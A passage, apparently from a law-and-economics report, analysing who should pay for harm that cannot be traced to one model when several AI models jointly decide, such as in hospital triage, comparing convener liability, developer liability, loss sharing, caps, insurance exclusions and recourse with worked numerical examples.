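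The rule's weakness is that careful operators pay nothing for accidents and so use their robots too much. Guerra and colleagues would expect manufacturers to correct this by charging for each use an amount that covers the expected liability. AI developers that charge by usage could do the same. Manufacturers would also have a reason to build in logs, which could show that an operator was negligent.

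With one developer and five hospital groups, this rule does better than the convener default. The developer would retrain its model because it would bear the untraceable loss. The hospital groups would run their checks because skipping them would be negligent, and a court can see whether a hospital ran a check. Harm and precautions would cost $3,300,000 a year, the lowest possible total, compared with $3,500,000 when only the conveners act. The rule does better because it puts the untraceable loss on the party whose precautions are hardest for a court to see.

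That is a serious argument against the convener default, but conveners also take precautions that a court would find hard to assess, such as whether a hospital group chose its models wisely or sent too many patients through the forum. The case for making the manufacturer pay is also untested. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that no legal system uses their rule and that they can offer only "theoretical conjectures" about how it would work.

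### Three manufacturers and a swimming pool

Guerra and colleagues assume a single "monolithic" manufacturer and leave aside how the companies behind a robot should divide its liability. A forum has several manufacturers, and they may be rivals. If the law made one manufacturer pay for everything, it would pay for its competitors' mistakes and they would pay nothing. If the law made them all pay equal shares, each would have the problem Holmstrom identified. In the numerical example, a developer that bore a third of the harm would spend about $2.3 million on research instead of $4 million, and the remaining harm would be $6.9 million instead of $4 million.

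The hospital example gives a similar result. A developer that bears a third of the loss still won't retrain once the checks are running, so the yearly total is $3,500,000, the same as under the convener default. Making all three jointly and severally liable would help the patient collect, but they would expect to split the bill afterwards, so each would still consider only its own share.

Charging by use becomes harder too. A developer can count the hospital group's requests, but the risk of each request depends on the other models, the voting rule and the patients. A developer that can't see these things might charge all medical forums the same high fee, however well their conveners had designed them.

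Parisi later extended the rule to any third party that controls an outside source of risk. In one of his examples, a swimmer injures another in a pool and neither was careless. Parisi would make the pool's operator pay, so that it had a reason to invest in safety and supervision beyond what ordinary law requires. Like the pool operator, a convener decides who takes part, sets the rules and can watch what happens. The theory originally made the manufacturer pay, but on this reading it could support making the convener pay instead.

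However, a pool operator collects fees from its swimmers and can charge more to those who create more risk. A convener pays its developers, so it can only offer less, and a developer with thousands of other customers can turn the offer down. Parisi would prefer to put the loss on the party that can more easily influence the others, but he also thinks the answer depends on whose precautions matter most. The convener has more control over how the models work together, while the developers are better placed to pass costs on. Parisi's theory doesn't establish which matters more in a forum.

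### Nuclear plants and their suppliers

Legislators have already had to choose between operators and suppliers in nuclear power. Under the international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant pays for an accident even if a supplier's equipment caused it, a rule lawyers call *channelling*. The usual justification is that victims know whom to claim from and only one company has to insure against the accident. Both reasons would apply to a convener.

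India followed this model only in part. Its 2010 liability act made the operator pay first but gave it unusually broad rights against suppliers. According to *SHANTI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the operator could recover its payment if a contract said so, if somebody had meant to cause the damage, or if the accident resulted from a supplier's act, including defective equipment or substandard services. Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025 Key Reforms and Liability Framework* says this right existed whatever the contract said. An Indian operator therefore had a protection that a convener bound by a developer's standard terms would lack.

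Norton Rose Fulbright calls suppliers' open-ended exposure under India's nuclear liability law a key factor in foreign reactor companies' reluctance to enter the Indian market, and ThePrint, an Indian news site, describes the operators' right of recourse as a big stumbling block for private companies. American suppliers campaigned against the law for years with their government's support, according to The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers*. The Wire also reports that in 2010 the Bharatiya Janata Party joined the Left in opposing attempts to weaken the recourse clause.

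In December 2025, a government led by the same party replaced the law with the SHANTI Act. The Act received presidential assent on 20 December, according to Sharma's *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026). Recourse against suppliers now depends mainly on contracts. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) says the bill makes only the operator liable, in line with a 1997 international convention. *Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that US companies can now compete to sell reactors there.

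India's experience suggests that suppliers with plenty of other customers may stay away if the law exposes them to unlimited recourse. It provides no evidence about whether recourse makes suppliers more careful, because the companies that recourse was meant to discipline were reluctant to enter the market. Accounts of India's experience come largely from law firms that advise investors and from commentators with a view on the policy.

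Channelling is also less risky for nuclear power than it would be for AI forums. Safety regulators examine a reactor's design before it can run, and an operator spending billions can send engineers to a supplier's factory and bargain hard over indemnities. A hospital group that spends $1,000 a year on a model can do neither. Legislators could respond by giving conveners a right of recourse that no contract can remove, as India did in 2010. But an AI developer that disliked such a law could stay in the country and change its terms to forbid the use of its model in medical forums. Most providers of AI tools can already change their terms whenever they like.

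## Would fewer organisations use such forums?

Even if every developer were willing to supply its models, conveners might decide that their forums were no longer worth running. That isn't always bad, because some forums do more harm than good, and Shavell's result about activity levels implies that strict liability gives their conveners a reason to close them. The objection concerns a *chill*, in which the rule also leads conveners to close forums whose benefits exceed their harms.

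### When a good forum loses money

Under the convener default, the hospital group would spend $200,000 on the independent check and still owe $500,000 for the injury the check doesn't prevent. It gains $600,000 a year from the forum and would pay out $700,000, so it would lose $100,000 a year and close the forum.

If the hospital group closed the forum, patients would lose much more than the group saved. With the check running, the forum is worth $600,000 a year to the group and $1,500,000 to patients, while the check and the remaining injury cost $700,000. Closing the forum would therefore cost society $1,400,000 a year unless something useful replaced it.

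Under the convener default, the hospital group pays for all the harm but receives less than a third of the benefit. When patients bear untraceable losses, the group ignores both their injuries and what they gain from the forum. The default makes it take account of the injuries but not the gains. IMDA's working group suggested that lawmakers deciding who should bear unforeseeable losses might consider whether the risks follow the benefits, and in this example they clearly don't.

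Who benefits from the forums determines whether the default closes the right ones. Suppose the hospital group runs two more forums, one to rearrange routine appointments and one to decide which patients can go home early. In each of the three forums, a check costs $200,000 a year and the injuries it doesn't prevent cost $500,000, for a total of $700,000.

| Yearly figure | Triage | Appointments | Early discharge |
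|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the hospital group | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Value to patients | $1,500,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Net value to society | $1,400,000 | −$200,000 | $300,000 |
| Group's result if it pays only for the check | $400,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Group's result under the convener default | −$100,000 | −$400,000 | $200,000 |

If the hospital group pays only for the checks, it runs all three forums, including the appointments forum, which does more harm than good. Under the convener default, it keeps only the early discharge forum. Closing the appointments forum saves society $200,000, but closing the triage forum costs it seven times as much.

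The hospital group could keep its triage forum open by charging slightly more than $10 per decision, far less than the $150 that patients gain on average. But a public hospital might not charge patients at all, and an insurer may pay a fixed sum for each emergency visit regardless of how the hospital triages patients. A company that sells its forum's decisions to other businesses can raise its prices more easily. Forum use would therefore probably fall most among public services and charities, which give away much of the benefit they create.

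### Going back to nurses

The hospital group has to triage its patients, so if it closed the forum it would probably go back to relying on nurses. Suppose nurses alone would be just as useful but would cause three serious injuries a year, compared with one for the forum and its check. Suppose also that patients could prove negligence in one of the nurses' three cases.

| | Forum with check | Nurses alone |
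|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries a year | 1 | 3 |
| Cost to society of injuries and the check | $700,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Cost to the group under the convener default | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost to the group under ordinary negligence law | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Under the convener default, the group would pay for every untraceable injury from the forum but only for the nurses' provable mistakes. Switching to nurses would therefore save it $200,000 a year, but two more patients would suffer serious injuries.

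But ordinary negligence law is biased the other way, in favour of forums. Someone injured by the forum's decision can't prove a claim, so the hospital group pays only for the check. It would prefer the forum even if the forum injured more people than the nurses did. The convener default would therefore replace an unfair advantage for forums with an unfair disadvantage. To make the choice neutral, the law would have to charge the group the same amount for the same injury, whether the forum or the nurses made the decision.

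Doctors who use AI already face a bias of this kind. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, medical AI isn't yet customary, so a doctor isn't negligent for not using it, but one who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may also be liable, so the safest course may be not to consult the AI.

### Adding a second model

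A hospital could also avoid the convener default by using a single model, whose mistakes would usually be traceable. The default could therefore discourage hospitals from adding a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

Suppose a hospital's single model causes four serious injuries a year, and the hospital has to pay for one of them because its staff were provably careless. Adding a second model that discusses each case with the first would prevent two of these injuries. If nobody could trace either of the remaining two to one model, the hospital would have to pay for both. Its annual bill would rise from $500,000 to $1,000,000, even though the second model had halved the number of injuries.

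In general, let *p* be the share of the single model's injuries that the hospital would have to pay for, and *r* the share that the second model prevents. If none of the remaining harm is traceable, adding the second model reduces the hospital's bill only if

r > 1 − p

In the ophthalmology experiment by Misaghi and colleagues, deliberation reduced the share of potentially harmful answers by 56%. If injuries fell by the same proportion, a hospital would save money by moving from one model to a council only if it was already paying for more than 44% of the injuries the single model caused, and patients can seldom prove negligence in that large a share of cases.

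This problem is easier to fix than the one raised by the comparison with nurses. Legislators could make hospitals strictly liable for wrong AI decisions however many models took part, but this law would be much broader than the convener default. They could also exclude a second model that can only refer a case to a doctor, since such a model can't make the patient wait.

### What happened to makers of other products

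No study seems to have measured how liability affects the use of decision forums. Economists have studied its effect on companies that develop new products, with mixed results.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that companies that spent more on liability insurance tended to spend more on research. At the average level of liability costs, the estimated effect was a 15% increase in research spending relative to sales, but at very high levels the effect was negative. A likely explanation is that liability rewards companies for designing safer products until it becomes so expensive that they give up. But the comparison covers different companies at one time, so it can't rule out that research-heavy companies simply needed more insurance.

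The convener default doesn't make a manufacturer pay, which limits how far this result applies. A 2017 study by Galasso and Luo is closer, because it concerns the liability of doctors, who use medical devices rather than make them. After some American states passed laws that made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell in those states compared with the others. Galasso and Luo think that doctors who face more liability want devices that reduce the risk of injury, and that this demand encourages companies to invent them. Conveners might likewise demand safer models. However, a hospital can avoid the convener default by not running a forum, whereas a surgeon faces malpractice claims whichever device they use.

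Supporters of the objection can point to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), which studied medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after widespread problems with its product. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had much more money. Around the same time, patients with silicone breast implants sued the silicone suppliers. Other suppliers became afraid to sell to implant makers.

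Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap grew as more suppliers left the market. American implant companies also lost ground to foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere more easily. The suppliers' own patenting didn't fall noticeably, because implants were a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused.

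Galasso and Luo suggest that AI is a natural setting for the same problem, since large suppliers may refuse to serve small, risky customers. In a forum, the developers are in DuPont's position, but the convener default moves liability for untraceable harm from them to the convener. Congress did something similar for implants in 1998, when it exempted from liability suppliers that had no part in designing or making them. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later, although Galasso and Luo offer this only as an illustration. The implant study is therefore a stronger argument against joint liability for all the developers than against the convener default. A right of recourse against the developers that no contract could remove might bring the problem back, as it did with suppliers to Indian nuclear plants.

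The study also provides little evidence about conveners. Implant companies stopped innovating because they couldn't buy materials, and the new lawsuits were mostly about other parties' liability.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a working paper, found that lawsuits against the maker of a product had a more limited effect. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and measured how often they applied to the Food and Drug Administration to sell new products. While a company was fighting large-scale lawsuits over one type of device, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Competitors that sold the same type of device also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. Applications for other devices didn't fall, patenting continued, and new products recovered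 soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits also tended to be safer.

If forums followed this pattern, a scandal over one triage forum might discourage other triage forums for several years without affecting those in banking or insurance. The comparison is imperfect because a wave of lawsuits ends, whereas the convener default would last as long as the law did. A hospital group that would lose $100,000 a year on its forum has no reason to reopen it after seven years.

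### Doctors who already use AI

Doctors' use of AI has grown quickly despite unsettled liability law. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of doctors said they used AI for at least one task at work, up from 38% in 2023. The most common task was summarising medical research. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, which is closer to what a triage forum does, and that share had risen by just five percentage points since 2024. Fear of liability could explain the slow growth, but the share using AI for translation, which seems less likely to lead to a large malpractice claim, rose by only four points.

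*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study covering fields such as medicine and law, found that people considered their legal liability when deciding whether to use AI. Uncertainty about how the law would apply also discouraged some of them from using it. They were more optimistic about AI for low-stakes work. Some worried about consequences that no liability rule would change. For example, judges might fear that a wrong decision made with AI would hurt them if they later ran for office.

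Doctors may overestimate their legal risk. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors, to judge an invented malpractice case. A patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who followed it an average of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended an unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to matter. The German groups also judged following the AI no more harshly than rejecting it.

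These results suggest that negligence law doesn't punish doctors for listening to AI. They don't carry over to the convener default, which applies whether or not anyone behaved reasonably. Tacconelli and colleagues also note that they studied doctors whose hospital had already adopted an AI tool, and did not address whether liability should make a hospital hesitate to adopt one.

The convener default could make hospitals less willing to provide a forum but their staff more willing to use one. In 2023, according to the AMA's *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI*, 87% of doctors said that not being held liable for an AI model's errors was important to their adopting AI. Under the default, the hospital group would pay for errors that could not be traced to one model, so the doctor or nurse who signed the decision would have less to fear.

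There is little research on this. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found that only 3% of the studies it covered mentioned malpractice. German doctors expected AI to protect them from liability, for instance by improving their records, while specialists in the Netherlands saw uncertainty over responsibility as a major disadvantage.

### Can a convener buy insurance?

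Insurance would make the hospital group's costs steadier but not lower. An insurer has to charge enough to cover the expected damages of $500,000 a year and its own expenses. If it added a fifth for expenses, the premium would be $600,000, and the group's yearly loss would grow from $100,000 to $200,000.

Insurance matters more to a small clinic. Suppose a clinic makes 1,000 triage decisions a year and gains $100,000 from its forum after paying for checks. At the same injury rate as the hospital group, it would cause a serious injury about once every ten years. If each injury led to a $500,000 claim, its expected damages would be $50,000 a year. The clinic could afford that average, but a single claim might force it to shut down. If it could buy cover for $60,000 a year, it would still be $40,000 ahead. If no insurer would cover it, it might stop using the forum out of caution, despite the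 expected profit.

Such cover may be getting harder to find. Many American businesses have a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone or damages property. In 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that ISO filed them in multiple states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026.

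| Exclusion | What it removes from cover |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

A convener would worry most about CG 40 47, while a vendor that sells ready-made forums would also have to watch for CG 35 08. CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text. Every model in the hospital's forum would meet that definition.

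The insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes of a loss. On that reading, an insurer could refuse an untraceable claim without facing the patient's problem of proving which model was responsible, because CG 40 47 would apply whichever model it was. A convener could then owe compensation under the default for a kind of injury that its general policy no longer covered.

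It isn't clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, ISO's parent company, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He argued that without them, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions could drive customers away.

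Some insurers have written their own exclusions. Berkley has what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, and even over a failure to notice that somebody else's content came from AI. But Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* notes that courts must read exclusions narrowly and won't enforce one that defeats the purpose of the policy. A convener could rely on that argument when AI played a small part in an injury, but would struggle to do so when AI models made the decision.

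Hospitals are better placed than many other conveners because malpractice insurance usually covers claims over treatment. An executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI had played a role in a claim. Some other insurers were adding special terms for practices that relied heavily on AI. But malpractice insurance developed around claims of careless treatment, so insurers might have to rewrite their policies to clearly cover a hospital that owed money without having done anything wrong.

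A few companies now sell insurance for AI. Armilla AI (2026) announced that it would cover up to $25 million per organisation, including losses caused by autonomous agents, which would pay for 50 of the hospital group's injuries. However, The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* explains that an earlier Armilla product would have paid in a case like Air Canada's only if the chatbot had performed well below expectations. The hospital's forum, with its check, causes one serious injury a year when it works as expected, so a policy with that condition might cover a sudden run of injuries but not the usual one. Armilla now advertises a broader "all risks" scope, so the condition may not apply to its newer policies.

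Insurers also face losses with several possible causes. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a product that combines cyber insurance with AI liability insurance. The product's rules set out in advance which policy applies when a loss involves a cyber incident, a failure of technology services and an AI system's behaviour. Fixed shares agreed between a convener and its developers would work in much the same way.

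Specialist insurers might also give conveners a reason to build safer forums. Fortune (2025) reports that a start-up called AIUC planned to combine safety standards, independent audits and insurance for AI agents, with lower prices for safer systems. An auditor would find a forum harder to assess than a single agent, because each developer may change its model several times a year. If the insurer couldn't keep up with these changes, it would have to charge even safe forums more, because it couldn't be sure they were safe.

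### When a clear rule could encourage adoption

Supporters of the convener default can reply that organisations dislike uncertainty as well as liability. Under negligence law, a hospital group can't easily predict whether a court will call its forum careless, and it may not find out for years. Under the default, it knows it will pay for untraceable harm and can budget for it. Some members of IMDA's working group thought clearer liability rules could make people more confident about using AI agents.

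The AMA's 2026 survey offers some support for this reply. Doctors ranked seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase trust in AI and the likelihood of adoption. Clear liability frameworks had the best average rank, and 31% of doctors put them first. But doctors who want clear rules on liability may hope that those rules will make someone else pay. Their answers therefore don't show that a hospital would welcome a clear rule that always made it pay.

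*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a 2026 survey of 109 healthcare workers in Romania, found that workers who knew more about liability for AI errors felt more confident about disclosing them. Those who felt more confident were also more likely to intend to adopt AI. Both correlations were moderate, and the survey covered a single centre, so it can't establish that legal knowledge makes people adopt AI. It also measured how well workers knew the existing rules, not how clear those rules were.

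Under the default, the hospital group would know that it had to pay even when it was not at fault, but it would still have to predict how many injuries there would be, which ones a court would treat as traced to a single model, and which decisions experts would later call wrong. A large group with many cases could estimate these things after a few years, but a new convener couldn't.

People might also accept a forum's decisions more readily if they knew they would receive compensation for a serious mistake. That trust could attract customers to an insurer that used a forum to settle claims, since customers can choose another insurer. Emergency patients usually go to the nearest hospital, so their trust would bring in little money. To keep the triage forum open, patients' trust would have to be worth at least $100,000 a year to the hospital group.

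## Sharing, capping or moving the loss

The hospital group closes its triage forum under the convener default because it would have to pay for every untraceable injury. Legislators could make it pay only part of the loss, but then someone else has to pay the rest and may change their precautions or prices in response.

### Five ways to divide the loss

The table assumes that nobody can trace any harm to one model or prove that a company was careless. All five hospital groups face the same rule, and for now the developers do not change their prices.

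| Who bears the loss | Does the group run its check? | Does the developer retrain? | Group's yearly cost | Does the forum run? | Do patients get paid? | Net value of each forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | No | No | $0 | Yes | No | $1,100,000 |
| Hospital group | It would, if it kept the forum | No | $700,000 | No | The forum injures nobody | $0 |
| Three developers, a third each | No | Yes, barely | $0 | Yes | Yes | $1,240,000 |
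| Group half, developers a sixth each | Yes | No | $450,000 | Yes | Yes | $1,400,000 |
| Group half, public fund half | Yes | No | $450,000 | Yes | Yes | $1,400,000 |

Net value is what the forum is worth to the group and its patients, minus the cost of injuries and precautions, whoever pays. If both the group and the developer took precautions, net value would be $1,440,000.

A company that bears part of the loss will pay for a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the company's share of the harm it prevents. The check costs $200,000 and prevents $500,000 of harm, so a group that bears half the loss saves $250,000 on injuries by running it. The group then pays $200,000 for the check and $250,000 for the remaining injuries, which leaves it $150,000 of the $600,000 it gains from the forum. Any share between 40% and 80% would work, because the group would skip the check if its share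 were smaller and close the forum if it were larger.

A half share also leads to the right decision on the group's other two forums, if a check halves the harm there too. The group would keep the early discharge forum and close the appointments forum, which does more harm than good.

The developers' half of the loss achieves much less. It helps to compensate patients but doesn't prevent any injuries, because retraining costs a developer $300,000 and saves it less than that. Without the checks, retraining prevents $1,000,000 of harm across the five forums, and a developer that bears a sixth of the loss saves about $167,000. With the checks, it saves about $83,000.

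Making the developers pay for all the harm, a version of manufacturer residual liability, persuades this developer to retrain. But the hospital groups then have no reason to run their checks, and each forum causes $800,000 of harm instead of $500,000.

Sharing can also make it harder for patients to collect. *Shared Liability and Excessive Care* (Guttel, Procaccia and Winter) reports that nearly 40 American states have amended their rules on harm caused by several parties, mainly to replace joint and several liability with liability for each defendant's own share. If the patient had to claim a sixth from each developer and one was bankrupt, the patient would lose about $83,000 of a $500,000 award. Legislators could avoid this by making the hospital group pay in full and then collect the developers' shares.

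### If developers raise their prices

A developer that earns $1,000 a year from a forum can't absorb $83,000 a year in expected damages. It would have to raise its price, spread the cost over its other customers or stop supplying triage forums.

If the three developers added their $250,000 share to the hospital group's bills, the group's yearly cost would return to $700,000 and it would close the forum. The group could afford an increase of up to $150,000, or 60% of the developers' share. It would also close the forum if the developers bore the whole loss and passed it on in full. A law could forbid contracts that make conveners reimburse developers, but stopping developers from raising their prices would be much harder.

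The economics of loss sharing is hard to apply to forums. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues assume that the injurer and the victim are strangers, like a driver and a pedestrian. A driver who has to pay for half of an accident can't recover the money by charging the pedestrian more later, but a developer can do so with a convener. Sharing the loss by law may therefore change little unless developers spread their part over customers who don't use forums. That would keep the triage forum open, but other customers, such as banks and airlines, would be paying for injuries it caused.

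A public fund would have to pay $250,000 a year for each forum. It avoids the price increase only if conveners don't finance it, because a levy on them would bring the hospital group's cost back to $700,000. Charging patients or their health insurers $25 per triage decision seems fairer, since patients gain $150 per decision on average.

The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets member states use compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable under the directive or when the liable companies are insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public revenue, though the directive wouldn't stop a country from using taxes. Under a correction of May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It provides only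 for payments to people harmed by a defective product, so a fund for all untraceable harm would need a broader legal basis.

### When nobody knows who could have prevented the harm

Carbonara and colleagues trace the idea of sharing a loss that was nobody's fault to medieval legal commentators and to Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century jurist who saw no reason to leave such a loss with the victim or to move all of it to the injurer. The idea has had little practical success. Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues observe that legal systems have mechanisms for sharing losses between careless parties but not between careful ones.

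*The Filtering Effect of Sharing Rules* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) defends sharing the loss when a court can't tell who should have acted. In its example, an accident causes $100 of harm, and only the injurer or only the victim could have prevented it. The court knows only that it was the injurer in 60% of such cases and the victim in 40%. The precaution costs either $30 or $70, with equal probability.

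If the injurer bears the whole loss, it takes the precaution whenever it can, because even a $70 precaution costs less than the $100 loss. The victim never takes precautions, so 40% of the accidents still happen. Preventing one of these $100 losses would have cost $50 on average, so each wastes an average of $50, and the average waste over all cases is $20. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest give $30, apparently because they multiply the $50 by the 60% of accidents that the rule prevents instead of the 40% that still happen.

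If the law instead splits the loss 60/40, the injurer stands to lose $60 and the victim $40. Either will spend $30 to prevent an accident, but neither will spend $70. The half of accidents that cost $70 to prevent therefore happen. Each wastes $30, the difference between the $100 loss and the cost of preventing it, so the average waste across all accidents is $15. This is still less than under full liability after the arithmetic is corrected.

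Suppose one party bears the whole of a $100 loss and the law moves $1 of it to the other. The second party starts taking precautions that cost less than $1, each of which prevents $100 of harm. The first party gives up only precautions that cost more than $99. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prove that some division of the loss always wastes less than putting it all on one party, provided that only one party could have prevented the accident. If high and low precaution costs are equally common, each party's best share equals the probability that it was the one that could have prevented the accident.

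Sharing the loss can lead to more accidents. If the cost of precautions varied evenly between $0 and $100, a 60/40 split would lower the average waste from $20 to $12 but raise the share of possible accidents that happen from 40% to 48%. A triage forum would spend less on precautions, but more patients would be injured. That is defensible only if the $500,000 figure for each injury covers everything the patient loses.

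The result is also harder to apply to four companies than to two parties. When a court doesn't know the probabilities, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest recommend equal shares. A hospital group and three developers would then bear a quarter each. The check would save the group only $125,000, so the group wouldn't run it. Retraining would save the developer $250,000, so it wouldn't retrain. Patients would receive compensation, but the companies would take no more care than if patients bore the whole loss. Treating the three developers as one party and assigning half the loss to the hospital group would at least give the group enough reason to run the check.

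In many forum cases, such as the kidney example, more than one party could have prevented the harm, and each has some reason to wait for another to act. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that sharing the loss can still help, but only if some precautions cost more than the harm. If precaution costs vary evenly, an equal split is best only when the highest possible cost is more than one and a half times the harm, a threshold of $750,000 for one of the triage injuries. Equal shares also lead to the most accidents in this version of their model.

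### When sharing leads to too much care

Guttel and colleagues point out that liability shared among injurers can also make them spend too much on precautions. They imagine two factories beside a lake. Contamination would cause 10 units of harm, and each factory could stop its own pollution with a filter that costs 6.

Suppose first that the lake becomes contaminated only if both factories pollute it. One filter would be enough to prevent this and would be worth buying. But if the factories share liability equally, each expects to pay 5, so neither spends 6 on a filter, which is the familiar problem of too little care.

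Now suppose that pollution from either factory is enough to cause the harm. Preventing it takes two filters, which together cost 12, so it would be better to accept the contamination and lose 10. But if one factory installs a filter, it is no longer a cause of the harm, and the other faces the full 10. The second factory then prefers to spend 6 on a filter. Both may end up buying filters because each fears that the other will. If the filters cost 4 and 8, the only stable outcome is that both factories buy them. The first would rather pay 4 for a filter than 5 for half the loss, which leaves the second to choose between paying 8 for a filter and 10 for the whole loss.

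Changing the shares doesn't help, because the factory without a filter pays for the whole loss regardless of the agreed division. Guttel and colleagues propose a new defence, under which a company would not bear the whole loss merely because another had taken excessive care.

The developers in the ECG example are like the factories on the second lake. Under the unanimity rule, one missed warning sign was enough to keep the patient waiting, so both developers would have had to improve their models to prevent the delay. But the factories can escape liability by taking care, whereas a developer that retrains its model still owes its sixth if nobody can trace the harm. Under strict liability, the result also requires precautions that remove nearly all of the risk, and even a well-run triage forum will injure some patients.

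The finding is therefore a weak argument against fixed shares, and a better one against letting developers avoid their share by proving their models were safe. If two of the three did so, the third developer's expected payment would rise from $83,000 to $250,000 per forum, and that developer might buy precautions that weren't worth their cost.

Placing the whole loss on one company can lead to overspending on prevention. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman, 2024) studies chains of companies in which one company's failure makes every later company fail too. If the first company to fail pays for everything, the earlier companies may spend more on prevention than the entire possible loss. In the paper's model, efficient rules also charge later companies part of the loss, since they might have failed anyway.

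A court that always blamed the model that made the first mistake would follow the rule Gudmundsson and colleagues criticise. In a forum, though, a later model may catch the mistake, which can't happen in their chains.

### Keeping the convener as payer

Legislators could also keep the convener default and adjust its terms. Five adjustments respond to different objections.

| Adjustment | Objection it answers | Main cost |
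|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment | Worthwhile forums close | Patients with severe injuries go partly unpaid |
| Compulsory insurance | Some conveners can't pay | Premiums are higher than expected damages |
| Recourse, with a duty to disclose evidence | Developers take less care, and conveners can't see their records | More lawsuits, and some developers may leave |
| Defence for conveners that meet testing and logging standards | Careful conveners pay even when they did nothing wrong | Patients lose out unless somebody else pays |
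| Relief for small or public conveners | Clinics and charities give up useful forums | Another payer has to cover the difference |

### Caps and compulsory insurance

The hospital group makes one payment a year when its check is running. A cap of $300,000 per injury would reduce its yearly cost to $500,000, so the forum would stay open. The group would also keep the check, because dropping it would mean a second $300,000 payment each year. The cap has to be between $200,000 and $400,000, because the group would save money by dropping the check if the cap were lower, and the forum would close if it were higher.

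Capping the group's total annual payments would work badly. With a $400,000 cap, the group would pay the same for one injury as for two, so spending $200,000 on the check would save it nothing.

A cap per injury makes the patient share the loss. Under a $300,000 cap, a patient would bear $200,000 of a $500,000 loss and $1,700,000 of a $2,000,000 loss. A public fund could pay the difference, but then the cap would no longer save the public any money.

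In Europe, a country couldn't cap what a company owes under the directive to a person injured by a defective product. But the directive doesn't affect national rules that impose liability for reasons other than a defect. A country could therefore probably adopt a convener default with a cap, though a patient who proved that the hospital group had built a defective forum could still claim the full amount.

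Compulsory insurance would ensure that a clinic with few assets could pay. But it does nothing to keep forums open and may close some, because premiums also cover the insurer's expenses. If those expenses raised the cost of covering half the loss by 20%, the hospital group would pay a premium of $300,000 and could still run the forum for $500,000.

The premium also has to fall when a convener takes care. If an insurer charged the hospital group the same amount with or without the check, the group would have no financial reason to run it. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, a law requiring insurance would effectively ban forums. Before making cover compulsory, legislators would need to find out whether insurers would sell it, or provide a public insurer as a last resort.

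### Recourse that a convener can use

A right of recourse is of little use to a hospital group that can't see the developers' records. The directive's disclosure rules would help. A court can order a defendant to hand over evidence, require it in an understandable form, and protect trade secrets during and after the case. The defendant can request evidence too, so a developer could ask for the hospital group's log.

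Someone who compensates the patient can take over the patient's claim, which is called *subrogation*. The directive allows such a payer to sue if the law or a contract gives it that right, and a convener default could do so automatically. The directive doesn't say whether a liability limit in the developer's terms would still apply. The limit can't reduce the patient's claim, but the developer would argue that the hospital group had agreed to it. Legislators should settle that question, because a cap of $1,000 would make the disclosed evidence worthless.

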